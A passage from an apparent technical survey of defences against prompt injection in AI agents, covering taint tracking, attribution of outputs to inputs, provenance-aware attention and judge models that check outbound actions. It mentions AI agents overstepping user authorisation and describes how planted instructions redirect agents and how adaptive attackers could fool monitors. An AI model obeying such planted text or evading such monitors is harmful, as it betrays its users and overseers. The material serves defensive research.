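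The 92 misses are harder to understand, because basic FIDES gives a call the label of the whole context and so should flag nearly every call that follows an untrusted email in the same session. Yet the baseline caught only 17 of the 40 implicit flows, and it flagged nothing in four frameworks (Google ADK, AgentScope, browser-use and Skyvern), which account for 40 of the misses. The baseline may not have recognised their tools, or it may have applied a narrower rule than Costa and colleagues did. Excluding the four frameworks raises its F1 only to 0.58. Some of the other misses reflect a real difference between the systems, especially the 25 missed flows across sessions or agents, which NeuroTaint's graph is designed to recover.

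TaintBench also suits NeuroTaint, because its five types of flow match NeuroTaint's five tests one for one. Cai and colleagues fixed the labels before comparing the systems, so they could not adjust the answers afterwards, but their choice of scenarios may still favour NeuroTaint. On the basic version of InjecAgent, a benchmark from another team, NeuroTaint scored 0.994 and FIDES 0.993. Both scored 0.760 on a filtered part of ToolEmu. These two benchmarks label unsafe actions instead of flows, so they cannot show which system traces sources better, but they do show that the large gap is specific to TaintBench.

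One setting probably favoured NeuroTaint. The usual embedding threshold was 0.60, but "safe-control policies" used 0.95, and that phrase most naturally refers to the scenarios with no flow to find. If so, NeuroTaint required a closer match in those scenarios than in the ones with real flows, which would reduce false alarms without causing any extra misses. A deployed monitor could not adjust its threshold this way, because its operators would not know in advance which runs are harmless.

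Cai and colleagues found that F1 stayed stable when they made small changes to one threshold at a time, but that does not show what would happen if every scenario used the same embedding threshold. In the worst case, with all 200 harmless scenarios flagged, NeuroTaint's F1 would be 0.64, still above the FIDES baseline but below the score for flagging everything. Removing the special setting could lower F1 by much less, because many of the harmless scenarios may contain clearly unrelated text. Until someone repeats the test with one threshold throughout, 0.928 is better read as an upper estimate.

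### From an audit to a decision before sending

NeuroTaint audits a run after it has finished, so it does not slow the agent down, but it cannot stop an email from being sent. On TaintBench, the audit took an average of 0.25 seconds per execution unit, and each query to the judge used about 457 tokens.

To block the email, the harness would have to hold the call until the audit returned an answer. The frameworks that NeuroTaint supports already notify it when a tool is about to start, so a developer could attach the check there. The accuracy would need to be measured again, because a live monitor would have only one run to work from, while the TaintBench results are based on the majority of five runs.

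The monitor would also need a rule for cases where the recipient's source is uncertain. An offline auditor can report that it found no source, but before a message is sent, an unknown source is a reason for caution. Fan and colleagues' PACT assigns low trust, without calling a language model, when its matching rules leave a recipient's origin ambiguous.

A confirmed flow does not justify blocking either. The Project X summary should come from the emails, so replacing them with a placeholder would make even the legitimate call disappear, since the assistant would have nothing to summarise. NeuroTaint does not determine whether a flow is harmful, although Cai and colleagues also tried giving its findings to a reviewing model.

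He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, designed a live test that tries to separate information from instructions. They define the control effect of outside text on a call *c* as

CE(*c*) = log *p*(*c*) − log *p*₀(*c*),

where *p*(*c*) is the probability that the agent proposes the call after reading the original text, and *p*₀(*c*) is the probability if the text supplies facts but no longer steers the agent. Commercial models do not expose these probabilities, so AttriGuard estimates the difference with a rerun:

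1. A language model rewrites the tool results. It turns structured data into prose, changes commands into reports of what the text states, and weakens claims that an action is necessary.
2. The harness keeps the agent's past actions fixed and asks the same agent for its next action, using the rewritten results. This avoids redrawing the earlier decisions.
3. If the rerun does not call the same tool, the harness blocks the original call. If the arguments match, it lets the call through.
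4. If only the arguments differ, a judge model decides whether the original call still fits the user's task.

In AgentDojo tests with four models, no fixed attack succeeded, task completion fell by about 3%, and token use roughly doubled. An attacker who knew the defence and could keep refining the attack text succeeded 6.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5. These results exclude 62 of the 944 attack cases, either because the attack needed no tool or because the user had explicitly let the untrusted text determine the action, for example by asking the agent to carry out the to-do list in a shared file.

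A single rerun can still mislead, because the agent may choose differently by chance. *AgentSentry* (2026), which is not the Agent-Sentry discussed earlier, repeats the test several times with tool effects disabled. Each run pairs either the user's real request or a neutral one with either the original tool result or a cleaned one. If the agent proposes an email even under the neutral request, but not when the tool result is cleaned, the tool result is the likely cause.

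Each replay delays the call and adds to the cost. Chinaei considered using selective replay in ARM to show whether a refusal really influenced the next call, but decided against it to keep the monitor fast and deterministic.

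## Tracing tokens to their source inside the model

NeuroTaint and AttriGuard work with the text that enters and leaves the model. An operator who runs the model on its own machines can also examine the model's internal computation and estimate which inputs shaped each word of the output. The main use so far is to reduce label creep.

### Passing on only the labels that mattered

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a response should inherit labels only from the inputs that influenced it. If the Project X summary drew only on the colleagues' emails, it would carry only those emails' labels, even with the stranger's email in the context, and the agent could send it to the manager.

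Siddiqui and colleagues tried two ways of finding the influential inputs. One used retrieval to choose what goes into the prompt. The other used a nearest-neighbour language model, which bases each next word partly on similar passages in a data store. In over 85% of cases in an agent test, they obtained a more permissive label than a baseline that relied on the model's introspection.

According to Costa and colleagues, the response regenerated from the influential messages is about as useful as the original. Regenerating it also limits the damage from errors. If the analysis wrongly discards the stranger's email, the new summary may be worse, but it cannot contain anything the stranger wrote. *RTBAS* (2025) gets similar protection by redacting the data whose labels it does not pass on. It stopped every attack that violated its policy on AgentDojo, and the agent's task performance fell by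 less than 2%.

A monitor could skip the second generation by keeping the original response and deleting only the label. This requires much more reliable attribution, because an attribution error would leave the stranger's influence in a summary marked as trusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still calls label propagation through language models an open problem. It suggests either measuring how much information an output carries about each input, or changing an input and observing the effect on the agent's actions.

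### How attention moves information

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, represents each token as a list of numbers and updates these lists in a series of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads. At position *t*, a head gives every position *i* up to and including *t* a weight *a*ₜᵢ between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. The head mixes information from those positions in proportion to their weights. When the assistant writes "second quarter", one head might give a weight of 0.6 to a colleague's "March" and 0.1 to the stranger's email. The other operations in a standard transformer treat each position separately, so information from an email can reach the summary only through attention. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, has 36 layers of 32 heads, so it computes 1,152 sets of weights for every token it writes.

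### Removing an input

The most direct test is leave-one-out, which doesn't need the attention weights. It removes one input, keeps the recorded output fixed, and measures how much the model's probability for that output drops. NeuroTaint uses a judge to predict what would happen without a source, whereas leave-one-out measures the effect of removing it, but only on the probability of the exact wording recorded.

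ContextCite, a 2024 method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removes many random combinations of inputs and fits a linear model to the results. Each input's weight in that model is its estimated contribution. TracLLM searches a long context step by step for the passages that contributed most, and combines several measures of contribution, including leave-one-out and Shapley values. It can take hundreds of seconds per response because every altered context requires another pass through the LLM.

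Leave-one-out fails when the same content appears twice, as does NeuroTaint's fifth test. Suppose two emails contain the attacker's address, and the model gives the recorded call a probability of 0.98. Removing either email leaves the probability at 0.98, but removing both lowers it to 0.01. Leave-one-out would give each email a score of zero, even though together they caused the call.

*Sightline* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) tested this by adding two extra copies of a value to prompts whose outputs repeated it. It measured how often the original passage scored higher than an unrelated one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. For leave-one-out, the rate fell from 92.9–96.6% to 54.0–68.8%, depending on the model. ContextCite had a higher range, 64.9–90.4%, probably because the random combinations it removes sometimes include every copy.

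### Reading the attention weights

Averaging the attention from an output to each passage takes less compute, but *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) identifies two problems with it. Usually only a few words in a passage receive meaningful attention, so averaging over a long passage dilutes their weight. Attention also spreads out when several passages support the same output, because the weights must add up to 1.

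AttnTrace therefore averages only the highest-scoring tokens in each passage. It repeats the measurement on random subsets of the context, so that competing passages appear together less often, and averages the results. On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, it traced planted instructions with a precision and recall of 0.95 each, compared with 0.80 for TracLLM, and took about 10 seconds instead of more than 100. These tests assume that somebody has already noticed a bad output. A live monitor would also have to handle ordinary outputs, where the passage with the most attention may be harmless.

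RTBAS also has an attention-based screener. The version that Xu and colleagues rebuilt for comparison weights attention by its gradient, which measures how much a small change in attention would affect the output.

### Measuring small changes with GIF

Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, measure influence without removing anything. They imagine adding a little random noise *U* to the numbers that represent a passage, and ask how much the next token *Y* would reveal about that noise. This is the mutual information *I*(*U*; *Y*), which is zero if the noise has no effect on the token. The exact value is too expensive to compute, so GIF uses an estimate:

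GIF = ½ log det(*I* + τ*M*), where *M* = *J*ᵀ*W*ᵀ*FWJ*

In this formula, *I* is the identity matrix and τ is the noise variance. *J* describes how the noise moves the model's internal state, and *W* converts that movement into changes in the scores of possible next tokens. *F*, the Fisher information, measures how much those changes affect the final probabilities. Computing even *M* in full would take thousands of passes, so the software estimates its overall size from a few random directions.

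Štorek and colleagues prove that the true flow exceeds this estimate by at most an error that becomes negligible as the noise shrinks. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The guarantee is local, so it covers tiny changes to the numbers but not what the model would have done if the stranger had written something different.

In one AgentDojo run, a planted message told the agent to forward the body of someone's email to the attacker. The agent sent the attacker calendar details instead, so the benchmark recorded a failed attack. GIF attributed 31% of the information behind the recipient's address to the planted message. A monitor that checks each argument separately could use such a result, because the recipient was wrong regardless of what the body contained.

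GIF doesn't measure whether an influence is harmful, so Štorek and colleagues also passed the one to three passages it ranked as most influential to a judge model. The judge's scores were 0.97 to 1.22 times those it got when reading the full run, depending on the model and measure. With only the top passage highlighted, the judge needed 63% to 73% fewer tokens on the two prompt-injection benchmarks. Most of the gain came from the weakest judge, Qwen3-8B, which otherwise had to find the decisive words among thousands of harmless ones.

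### Why near-certain answers hide their cause

Gradients and Fisher information can understate an input's influence when the model is almost certain of a token, a weakness that matters for agents. If the model is choosing between two tokens and gives one of them probability *p*, the Fisher information about their scores is *p*(1 − *p*). That is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, but 0.0099 when *p* is 0.99 and about 0.0001 when *p* is 0.9999. A small change to an input therefore has little effect on an almost certain answer, even if that input is the only reason for the certainty.

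Xu and colleagues construct an example in which an input *u* determines the choice between two tokens with scores of 20*u* and 0. At *u* = 1, the model chooses the first token with a probability of 0.999999998. The gradient is 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ and the Fisher influence is 8.2 × 10⁻⁷, so both methods would show almost no flow, even though changing *u* to −1 reverses the answer. Removing the input may reveal the flow here, but not if the output would be just as likely without it. If its probability is at least 0.99 in both cases, its log-probability can change by at most about 0.01.

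For one in five outputs in their data, Qwen3-8B left less than 1% of the probability to other tokens. A yes-or-no decision about whether to send an email could easily be this confident. On the most confident fifth of outputs, even a strengthened version of GIF that covered 32 output tokens ranked a true source above an unused input between 62.5% and 75.3% of the time. Leave-one-out did so 84.2% to 88.9% of the time.

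### The reading mass and the routing bound

Sightline measures attention but learns from examples which attention matters. It is designed for programs that fill placeholders in a prompt template with data, such as a user's query or a retrieved document. For each placeholder, it decides whether the data *reached* the output, meaning that the output copies or transforms the data, or that the data determines a decision, a value or the format. Data can therefore reach a yes-or-no answer that contains none of the original words.

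The basic measurement is the reading mass, the total attention that one head pays to a passage *S* when the model is about to write a token:

*m*ₜ(*S*) = sum of *a*ₜᵢ over all tokens *i* in *S*

If an attention head gives weights of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.05 to the three tokens of a short passage, the reading mass is their sum, 0.40. Sightline runs the recorded prompt and output through the model once and computes three statistics for every head: the average reading mass, the peak reading mass, and the passage's share of the head's total attention to the prompt. This produces 3,456 numbers per placeholder for Qwen3-8B.

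The reason for measuring attention is a result that Xu and colleagues call the routing bound. For a single head,

‖∂*o*ₜ / ∂*h*ₛ‖ ≤ *a*ₜₛ *c*ₜₛ

where *h*ₛ represents the source token *s*, *o*ₜ is what the head contributes at position *t*, and *c*ₜₛ depends on the model's weights and the current text. The left side measures how strongly a small change in the source affects the head's output. A source token can affect the head through the information it supplies or through the attention it attracts, and both effects are proportional to *a*ₜₛ. If the head pays no attention to the token, a small change to the token has no effect.

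Information can also travel indirectly, such as from an email to a later token in the prompt and from there to the summary. The full theorem multiplies the bounds along every such route through the layers and adds up the results. This is taint tracking with attention weights as the links. Sightline measures only the direct route from the passage to the output. On Qwen3-8B, this route accounted for a median of 71% of the effect of removing a placeholder. Adding routes through one intermediate token did not make Sightline more accurate.

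### Reading a passage without using it

The routing bound limits how much a passage can influence the output, but heavy attention does not prove that it did. A head might attend to a passage and extract nothing useful, or one head might cancel another. Suppose head A gives a weight of 0.6 to the stranger's email and 0.4 to a colleague's. Head C attends only to the stranger's email and writes −0.6 times what A would extract from it. If *x* and *y* are what A extracts from the two emails, the heads together contribute

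0.6*x* + 0.4*y* − 0.6*x* = 0.4*y*.

The stranger's email has no effect, even though both heads attend to it more than to the colleague's. Any score that always rises with attention would wrongly rank the stranger's email above the colleague's.

Sightline uses logistic regression, a simple statistical model that gives each measurement a positive or negative weight. It learns the weights from calls whose placeholders are already labeled. When Xu and colleagues forced the score to rise with attention, its ranking accuracy on development data fell from 96.5% to about 92%. Averaging the attention heads in each layer also lowered accuracy, because the average hides what individual heads do.

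Low attention does not prove the absence of influence either. In another constructed example, a head gives a passage only 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ of its attention, but a different value in the passage would attract nearly all of it and reverse the output. Denning's example, where an assignment that never ran still reveals the value of *a*, is similar. Xu and colleagues found no such case in their data. All 11,746 true flows on Qwen3-8B had a reading mass of at least 0.01 in at least 11 heads. Because such a case could still exist, Sightline's guarantee is statistical.

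### Calibrating to a chosen miss rate

The method, conformal calibration, sets a threshold from past examples so that new ones fall below it at no more than a chosen rate. Here a miss is an input that reached the output but loses its label. Sightline sets the threshold as follows:

1. Choose a miss rate α, such as 1%.
2. Collect labelled calls from *n* separate groups of programs.
3. Pick one call at random from each group, then one input that truly reached its output, and compute that input's score.
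4. Sort the *n* scores. The threshold is the *k*-th smallest, where *k* is α(*n* + 1) rounded down.
5. On new calls, keep the label of every input that scores at least the threshold and remove the others.

With 1,000 groups and α = 1%, *k* is 10. If a new group resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the probability that it falls below the threshold is at most 10/1,001. With fewer than 99 groups, *k* is zero and the monitor cannot remove any labels at that miss rate. Each group is a repository family, which is a code repository and its forks. Calls within a family often share a template and tend to be missed together, so counting each call as independent evidence would overstate the evidence.

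Calibration works with any score, but if the score is poor, few unused inputs can be removed. If more than 1% of true flows score close to zero, as confident answers do under GIF, the threshold has to drop to that level, and nearly every unused input will score above it.

### Results on unseen programs

Xu and colleagues trained Sightline on 8,105 placeholder-output pairs and tested it on 19,672 pairs from 2,103 repository families not used in training. The test used four models: Qwen3-8B, Granite 4.2 3B, Gemma 4 E2B and Nemotron 3 Nano 4B. The table shows the lowest and highest results across the models.

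| Method | Macro-F1 | Ranking accuracy, duplicated content | Ranking accuracy, most confident fifth | Unused inputs removed at 1% misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 81.1–86.7 | 99.0–100.0% | 90.9–96.0% | 43.9–65.6% |
| Replacing the input | 78.7–80.5 | 88.3–91.8% | 87.3–90.1% | 15.0–22.2% |
| ContextCite | 76.6–79.1 | 64.9–90.4% | 89.4–90.2% | 14.6–18.8% |
| Leave-one-out | 75.2–78.8 | 54.0–68.8% | 84.2–88.9% | 13.2–18.9% |
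| RTBAS | 72.9–74.1 | 84.2–98.7% | 82.8–88.5% | 14.7–29.4% |
| AttnTrace | 65.2–70.3 | 70.6–95.9% | 78.6–86.3% | 21.8–26.8% |
| GIF, 32 tokens | 59.6–67.8 | 62.6–73.7% | 62.5–75.3% | 0.6–12.1% |

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for used and unused inputs, so a method that keeps every label scores only about 47. Except on duplicated content, Sightline's lowest results come from Nemotron, in which only 4 of 42 layers use attention. Most of the other layers can carry information without attention.

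Only 12% to 14% of the placeholders failed to reach the output, so about 13 of every 100 labels were unnecessary. Sightline would remove roughly six to nine of these, along with about one of the 87 that were needed. This may be a good trade for a developer who wants fewer refusals, but the needed label it removes could be the one on the stranger's email.

Sightline took a median of 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call, and GIF took 7 to 14 times as long. Recording attention while Qwen3-8B generated its answer added about 2% to generation time. By comparison, asking a commercial model about a single placeholder took about 13 seconds and cost $0.041.

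Sightline had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, but the other methods still trailed it by 3.2 to 23.8 points when Xu and colleagues gave them the same labels and some basic facts about each call, such as its length. A probe trained on the model's internal state, a method that can also be used to detect credentials, scored only about 70 to 72.

GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1 assigned the labels, discussing disagreements and then deciding by majority. Their initial agreement was substantial but not perfect, so the scores partly measure agreement with three language models. A language model also reconstructed the input values from code, since the researchers could not record real users' data. A separate check avoided the labelling problem by planting unique values in prompts. The planted value appeared word for word in 476 outputs. Sightline reported all of these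 flows, while AttnTrace found 34% to 76% of them, depending on the model. The check covers only exact copying, which a canary would also have caught.

### Half the label creep in an agent

The researchers then applied Sightline to a Qwen3-8B agent under attack in AgentDojo. They analysed 120 tool-call turns containing 517 input-call pairs, and accepted a miss rate of 5% instead of 1%. Sightline removed 50.0% of the labels that came from unused inputs and missed 3.9% of true flows. AttnTrace removed 38.3%, and no other method removed more than 15.7%.

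The team also applied an integrity policy like that of FIDES. After Sightline had removed labels, the policy still blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack. With so few attacks, the true failure rate could be as high as about 8%.

Xu and colleagues counted labels rather than completed tasks, and removing labels does not always allow more tasks to be completed. If a call has two unnecessary untrusted labels and the monitor removes only one, the harness still blocks the call. The method they tested also could not help with the original Project X summary if the user asks for all three emails to be summarised, because that summary does use the stranger's email.

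GIF looks worse in the results from Xu and colleagues than in its original paper. Štorek and colleagues reported average ranking scores of 75% to 91% for detecting successful AgentDojo attacks, depending on how many top tokens they counted. In the Sightline agent test, no competing method, including GIF, scored above 73.6%. The two teams used different runs, and one judged whole runs while the other judged single calls. Xu and colleagues also wrote their own versions of every competing method. The explanation of why GIF fails on confident outputs is therefore more reliable than the exact size of the gap.

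### When an attacker chooses the input

A 1% miss rate is an average over calls like those used for calibration. If one phrasing in a hundred gets past the monitor, an attacker who can test many phrasings will look for that one and use it every time. The miss rate for that phrasing could be 100%, because calibration limits only the average.

*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference such a search can make, though it tested models, not monitors. A fixed set of planted instructions never succeeded against the open model GPT-OSS-20B. Attack models trained by trial and error succeeded up to 97% of the time. None of Sightline's six sets of experiments includes an attacker who adapts the text to its scores. AttnTrace was tested against such an attacker, and the paper reports that it held up.

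Misses can add up even without an attacker. If a piece of data passes through ten model calls and each has an independent 1% chance of dropping its label, the data loses its label about 9.6% of the time. A new application can also differ too much from the calibration programs for the guarantee to hold. When Xu and colleagues calibrated on one collection of programs and tested on another, misses stayed near 1%. This is encouraging for ordinary software changes, but less so for text written to deceive the monitor.

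A stricter calibration sets a separate threshold for each level of confidence, which stops misses from concentrating in the most certain answers. With this calibration, Sightline still removed 42.5% to 61.0% of the unused inputs. For the Project X assistant, a developer could also exempt some labels from removal, such as those on the recipient of an email.

### Reading a closed model through an open one

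Commercial providers do not expose attention weights, but an open model can serve as a surrogate by processing the closed model's recorded prompt and output. Xu and colleagues treated each of their four models as closed in turn and used the other three as surrogates to process its calls. Across the twelve combinations, accuracy ranged from 4.2 points lower to 3.2 points higher than when the model processed its own calls. Štorek and colleagues found that a surrogate with 0.6 billion parameters worked almost as well for GIF as the original models, one of which was 200 times larger.

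A surrogate can show which inputs would help it produce the same words as the closed model. If the summary mentions a missed March date and only one email contains it, most models will probably attend to that email. This is evidence about the text, but it doesn't establish what happened inside the closed model. The routing bound also applies only to the surrogate's own calculation. The two models may differ most in an attack, where the closed model might follow a planted instruction that the surrogate would have ignored.

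Xu and colleagues also turned off the reasoning that the models generate before they answer. If a commercial model selects a recipient during hidden reasoning, the surrogate receives the selection without the steps that led to it. The "closed" models in their test were small open ones, so the results do not show how well the method would work with a leading commercial model.

### Marking origin inside the model

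The harness already records which tokens came from the user and which came from an email. Developers can build this information into the model so that it treats the two differently, instead of working out the tokens' influence afterwards.

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, give each token one of four ring numbers: 0 for the operator's instructions, 1 for the assistant's own text, 2 for the user's input and 3 for external content. Their provenance-aware transformer adds a learned marker for the ring to the token's representation. A second learned value, *b*, depends on the rings of both tokens and changes the attention score between them:

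score = (*q* · *k*) / √*d* + *b*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ)

Here *q* and *k* are the lists of numbers that the head compares, *d* is their length, and *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ are the two rings. Training makes *b*(1, 3) strongly negative, so the assistant's text attends less to external content. The first stage of fine-tuning teaches the model what the rings mean, and the second teaches it to resist planted instructions.

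On four datasets, attacks almost never succeeded, and the model followed general instructions about as well as the original. Zhang and colleagues also report that the design resisted attackers with full access to the model. However, their formal requirement to preserve usefulness covers only the first three rings. An email assistant has to read external content closely, so the overall result doesn't show whether it would still summarise the stranger's email well.

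Heads of Security leaves the original model's weights unchanged and trains only a set of gates, which multiply the attention that each head gives to trusted, untrusted and formatting tokens. Suppose a head gives equal attention to the user's request and an instruction planted in an email. With gates of 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the planted instruction's share falls from 50% to 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. Other heads can still use the facts in the email. For Llama-3.3-70B, this method trains 46,080 parameters, compared with 349 million for SecAlign, which fine-tunes the model to ignore planted instructions.

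| Llama-3.3-70B | Original | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest success rate of trained attacks | 99% | 82% | 1% |
| Fixed attacks on AgentDojo | 23.1% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed without attacks | 53.7% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| AgentDyn tasks completed without attacks | 33.7% | 41.7% | 18.3% |

The trained attacks in the first row had no access to the model's internals. With full access to GPT-OSS-20B, an automated search still broke the gated version, but it needed about three times as much computation to succeed in half the cases. The gated model was also substantially less useful on AgentDyn. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks legitimately require the agent to follow outside instructions, such as the steps for installing software, and that the gates do not decide which instructions the user has authorised. The gates target instructions,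 so a false statement that the manager has a new address could still mislead the model.

Another drawback for monitoring is that the gates make the model report fewer planted instructions. When the researchers asked GPT-OSS-20B to summarise emails and report any planted instructions, the original model reported 11.0% of them and the gated model reported 3.1%. Some heads had learned to pay more attention to untrusted text, and with only those heads' gates switched on, the model reported 28.2%. This suggests that the changes that help a model ignore planted text can also make it less likely to warn anyone about it.

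## Judging whether an outbound action serves the user's request

An outbound-intent check tests whether the user wanted the assistant to take a proposed action, such as sending an email. Even perfect knowledge of which inputs shaped the email would not settle this. A judge, usually a second language model, receives the user's request, the proposed call with its arguments, and sometimes the history of the run. It then allows the call, blocks it or prompts the user for a decision.

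| The user's request | The proposed call | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Summarise my Project X emails and send the summary to my manager" | Send the summary to the manager | Allow |
| The same | Send the top email in the mailbox to the stranger's address | Block |
| "Deal with my inbox" | Answer a client's question about timing by giving the new, later delivery date | Ask |

The request for a summary specifies the action, the content and the recipient, so the judge can compare each with the call. "Deal with my inbox" might well include answering the client, but the user may not want the client to hear about the delay yet, and the judge can't tell from the request or the call whether they do.

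### How much the judge should read

Even the clear match depends on the manager's address, which the request leaves out. A judge that reads only the request and the call cannot tell whether the address belongs to the manager or to the client with the same first name. It could check the emails, where a colleague may have copied the manager in. But it would then also read the stranger's email, which might contain a false new address for the manager or a claim that the user has already approved the transfer. Text that misled the agent may mislead the judge in the same way, especially if both run on the same model.

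The agent's own explanations carry a similar risk. They can show why an odd-looking step makes sense for the task, but an agent that has followed a planted instruction may also explain convincingly why the step was necessary. Between 2024 and 2026, designers mostly responded by giving the judge less information.

### Contribution scores in Task Shield

Task Shield, which Jia, Qin and colleagues presented in *The Task Shield* (2024), asks whether each step serves the user's tasks instead of whether it looks harmful. For a tool call, it works as follows:

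1. A language model extracts every instruction from the user's messages. For Project X, these are to summarise the emails and to send the summary to the manager.
2. The agent proposes a call, and the judge scores from 0 to 1 how much the call contributes to each task.
3. The software adds up the scores.
4. If the total is zero, the harness does not run the call. The agent receives a warning and a reminder of the user's tasks, and can try again.

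For a call *e* and user tasks *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the total is

*C*(*e*) = *c*(*e*, *t*₁) + … + *c*(*e*, *t*ₙ).

Scores between 0 and 1 allow for intermediate steps. If the user asks to book a meeting room, checking which rooms are free scores highly even though it books nothing. Task Shield also looks for instructions in tool results and warns the agent about any that do not serve the user's tasks.

The judge is supposed to give a score of zero when the arguments do not fit the task. Jia and colleagues give the example of an email that goes to Bob when the user named Alice. But the threshold is zero, so a call goes through if it gets a positive score on any task. If the Project X email were addressed to the wrong client and the judge scored it 0.3 because it at least sent the summary, the harness would send it.

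In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, Task Shield cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 47.7% to 2.1%. With no attack, the agent completed 71 of 97 tasks with the defence and 67 without it. Each task ran only once, so chance could explain the difference, but the check did not noticeably reduce the agent's usefulness. The tests used one benchmark and one family of models, and none of the attacks was tailored to the judge. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a tailored attack could succeed, which is plausible because their judge reads much of the conversation history, including tool results.

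The method also needs many extra model calls. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025) reports that checks of this kind substantially increase token use. It gives Task Shield as an example because every tool call and every result triggers more processing.

### LlamaFirewall and the agent's reasoning

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of defences from Meta that includes a judge called AlignmentCheck. After each step, it receives the user's goal, the agent's earlier reasoning and actions, and the latest action. It does not receive tool results directly, so a planted instruction can reach it only through text the agent writes.

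A run in the paper shows this happening. A user had asked for a shopping order, and a line planted in a search result imitated a new user message asking to start over and list saved apartments. The agent wrote that the user had changed their request and called the apartment tool. The false claim would therefore reach AlignmentCheck as the agent's own reasoning. All six Llama models tested as judges still flagged the call, although the smallest gave an unrelated reason. The mismatch was easy to spot because an apartment search is so different from a shopping order.

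Closer mismatches are harder to catch because of how the prompt defines misalignment. Under the prompt, the judge should flag only actions clearly unrelated to the user's goal and, when in doubt, assume the action is fine. It should also pass an action that is "related to the original objective, but not directly aligned". A Project X summary addressed to the wrong client is closely related to the request, so a judge following these instructions could let it through.

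AlignmentCheck, with Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, detected over 83% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless scenarios on Meta's own benchmark of 300 of each. In a replay of recorded AgentDojo runs from ten agents, it cut attack success from 17.6% to 2.9%, but task completion fell from 47.7% to 43.1% because it wrongly flagged almost one in ten of the harmless runs that had succeeded. An agent can't recover from a false alarm in a replay, so a live agent might lose fewer tasks. Smaller judge models also stopped attacks, but some of them blocked far more useful work.

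### TokenWall's records and escalation

*Token-Flow Firewall* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenWall, a system for protecting agents that keep memories and skills between sessions. TokenWall checks each transfer using a short record instead of the full history. The record contains the text to be transferred, its source and destination, the agent's permissions, and a summary of what the owner wants. Only the owner's explicit requests and trusted signals from the harness can contribute to that summary. TokenWall can use text from emails and web pages as evidence about the transfer, but not about the owner's wishes.

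For a pending email, the procedure is as follows:

1. The harness holds the email and builds the record.
2. Fixed rules block clear violations, such as a destructive action without authorisation. They also mark warning signs for the judge, including secrets and vague recipients such as "the usual" address.
3. A small model on the same machine scores the risk, its own uncertainty and several other properties. It chooses to allow the email, rewrite it, block it or ask the owner.
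4. The software checks any rewrite. An invalid rewrite, a malformed report or a timeout blocks the email.
5. If the scores are clear enough, the decision stands. Otherwise, a larger model decides.

The small model can allow a transfer by itself only if it scores the risk at 0.20 or less and its uncertainty at 0.25 or less. TokenWall can also rewrite a transfer instead of allowing or blocking it. For example, it could remove a password from a progress report and still send the report. In tests on attacks that a rewrite could fix, the small model's rewrites removed the danger in 66.7% of cases and never deleted harmless content. The larger model's rewrites removed the danger in 88.9% of cases but kept the harmless content only 75% of the time.

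On 88 attack cases from CIK-Bench, a benchmark for persistent agents, 12.5% of attacks succeeded against TokenWall and 14.7% against the best competing system. The difference is only two attacks (11 versus 13), too small to establish which system is better. TokenWall let 37 of 38 harmless cases through without asking anyone and added an average of 0.69 seconds. Without escalation to the larger model, the attack success rate rose to 20.4%.

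TokenWall also referred 29 of the attack cases (33%) to the owner. The reported percentages for successful attacks, refusals and referrals add up to 100%, so every referral is counted as a prevented attack in the 12.5% figure. A referred attack would be prevented only if the owner said no.

The judge still reads the text it is checking, and an outsider may have written some of it. Wang and colleagues tested a fixed set of attacks, so their results do not show how TokenWall would perform against a message written to fool its judge.

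### Chrome's critic and Claude Code's auto mode

Deployed checkers give the judging model even less information. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's User Alignment Critic, a separate Gemini model that reviews each action the browser agent proposes. The critic receives metadata about the action but no unfiltered web content, so a malicious page cannot send it instructions directly. If the critic vetoes an action, it returns a reason and the agent makes a new plan. After repeated failures, the agent can hand control back to the user. A version of the critic also checks whether a new website is relevant to the task before the agent visits it.

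If the metadata the critic sees includes an email's recipient but not its body, the critic could catch the stranger's address but not a summary that leaves out the missed deadline. Parker gives no false-positive or miss rates. Chrome's agent is also supposed to ask the user before it sends a message or completes a purchase, so its safety does not depend on the critic alone.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* is the best source on error rates. Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's requests for user approval. The agent can read files, and edit those within the project, without a check. For riskier actions, a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. A fast first stage allows or flags each action, leaning towards flagging, and a second stage reasons about the flagged actions.

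Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

| Stages used | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Attempts to send data out missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more of the dangerous actions through. The 17% is about nine of only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

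Anthropic also tested the classifier with different inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because the agent's account of events affected its decision. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Including the user's messages but not the tool results is therefore a compromise. Its drawback is that if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent got the job's number from a database or made it up.

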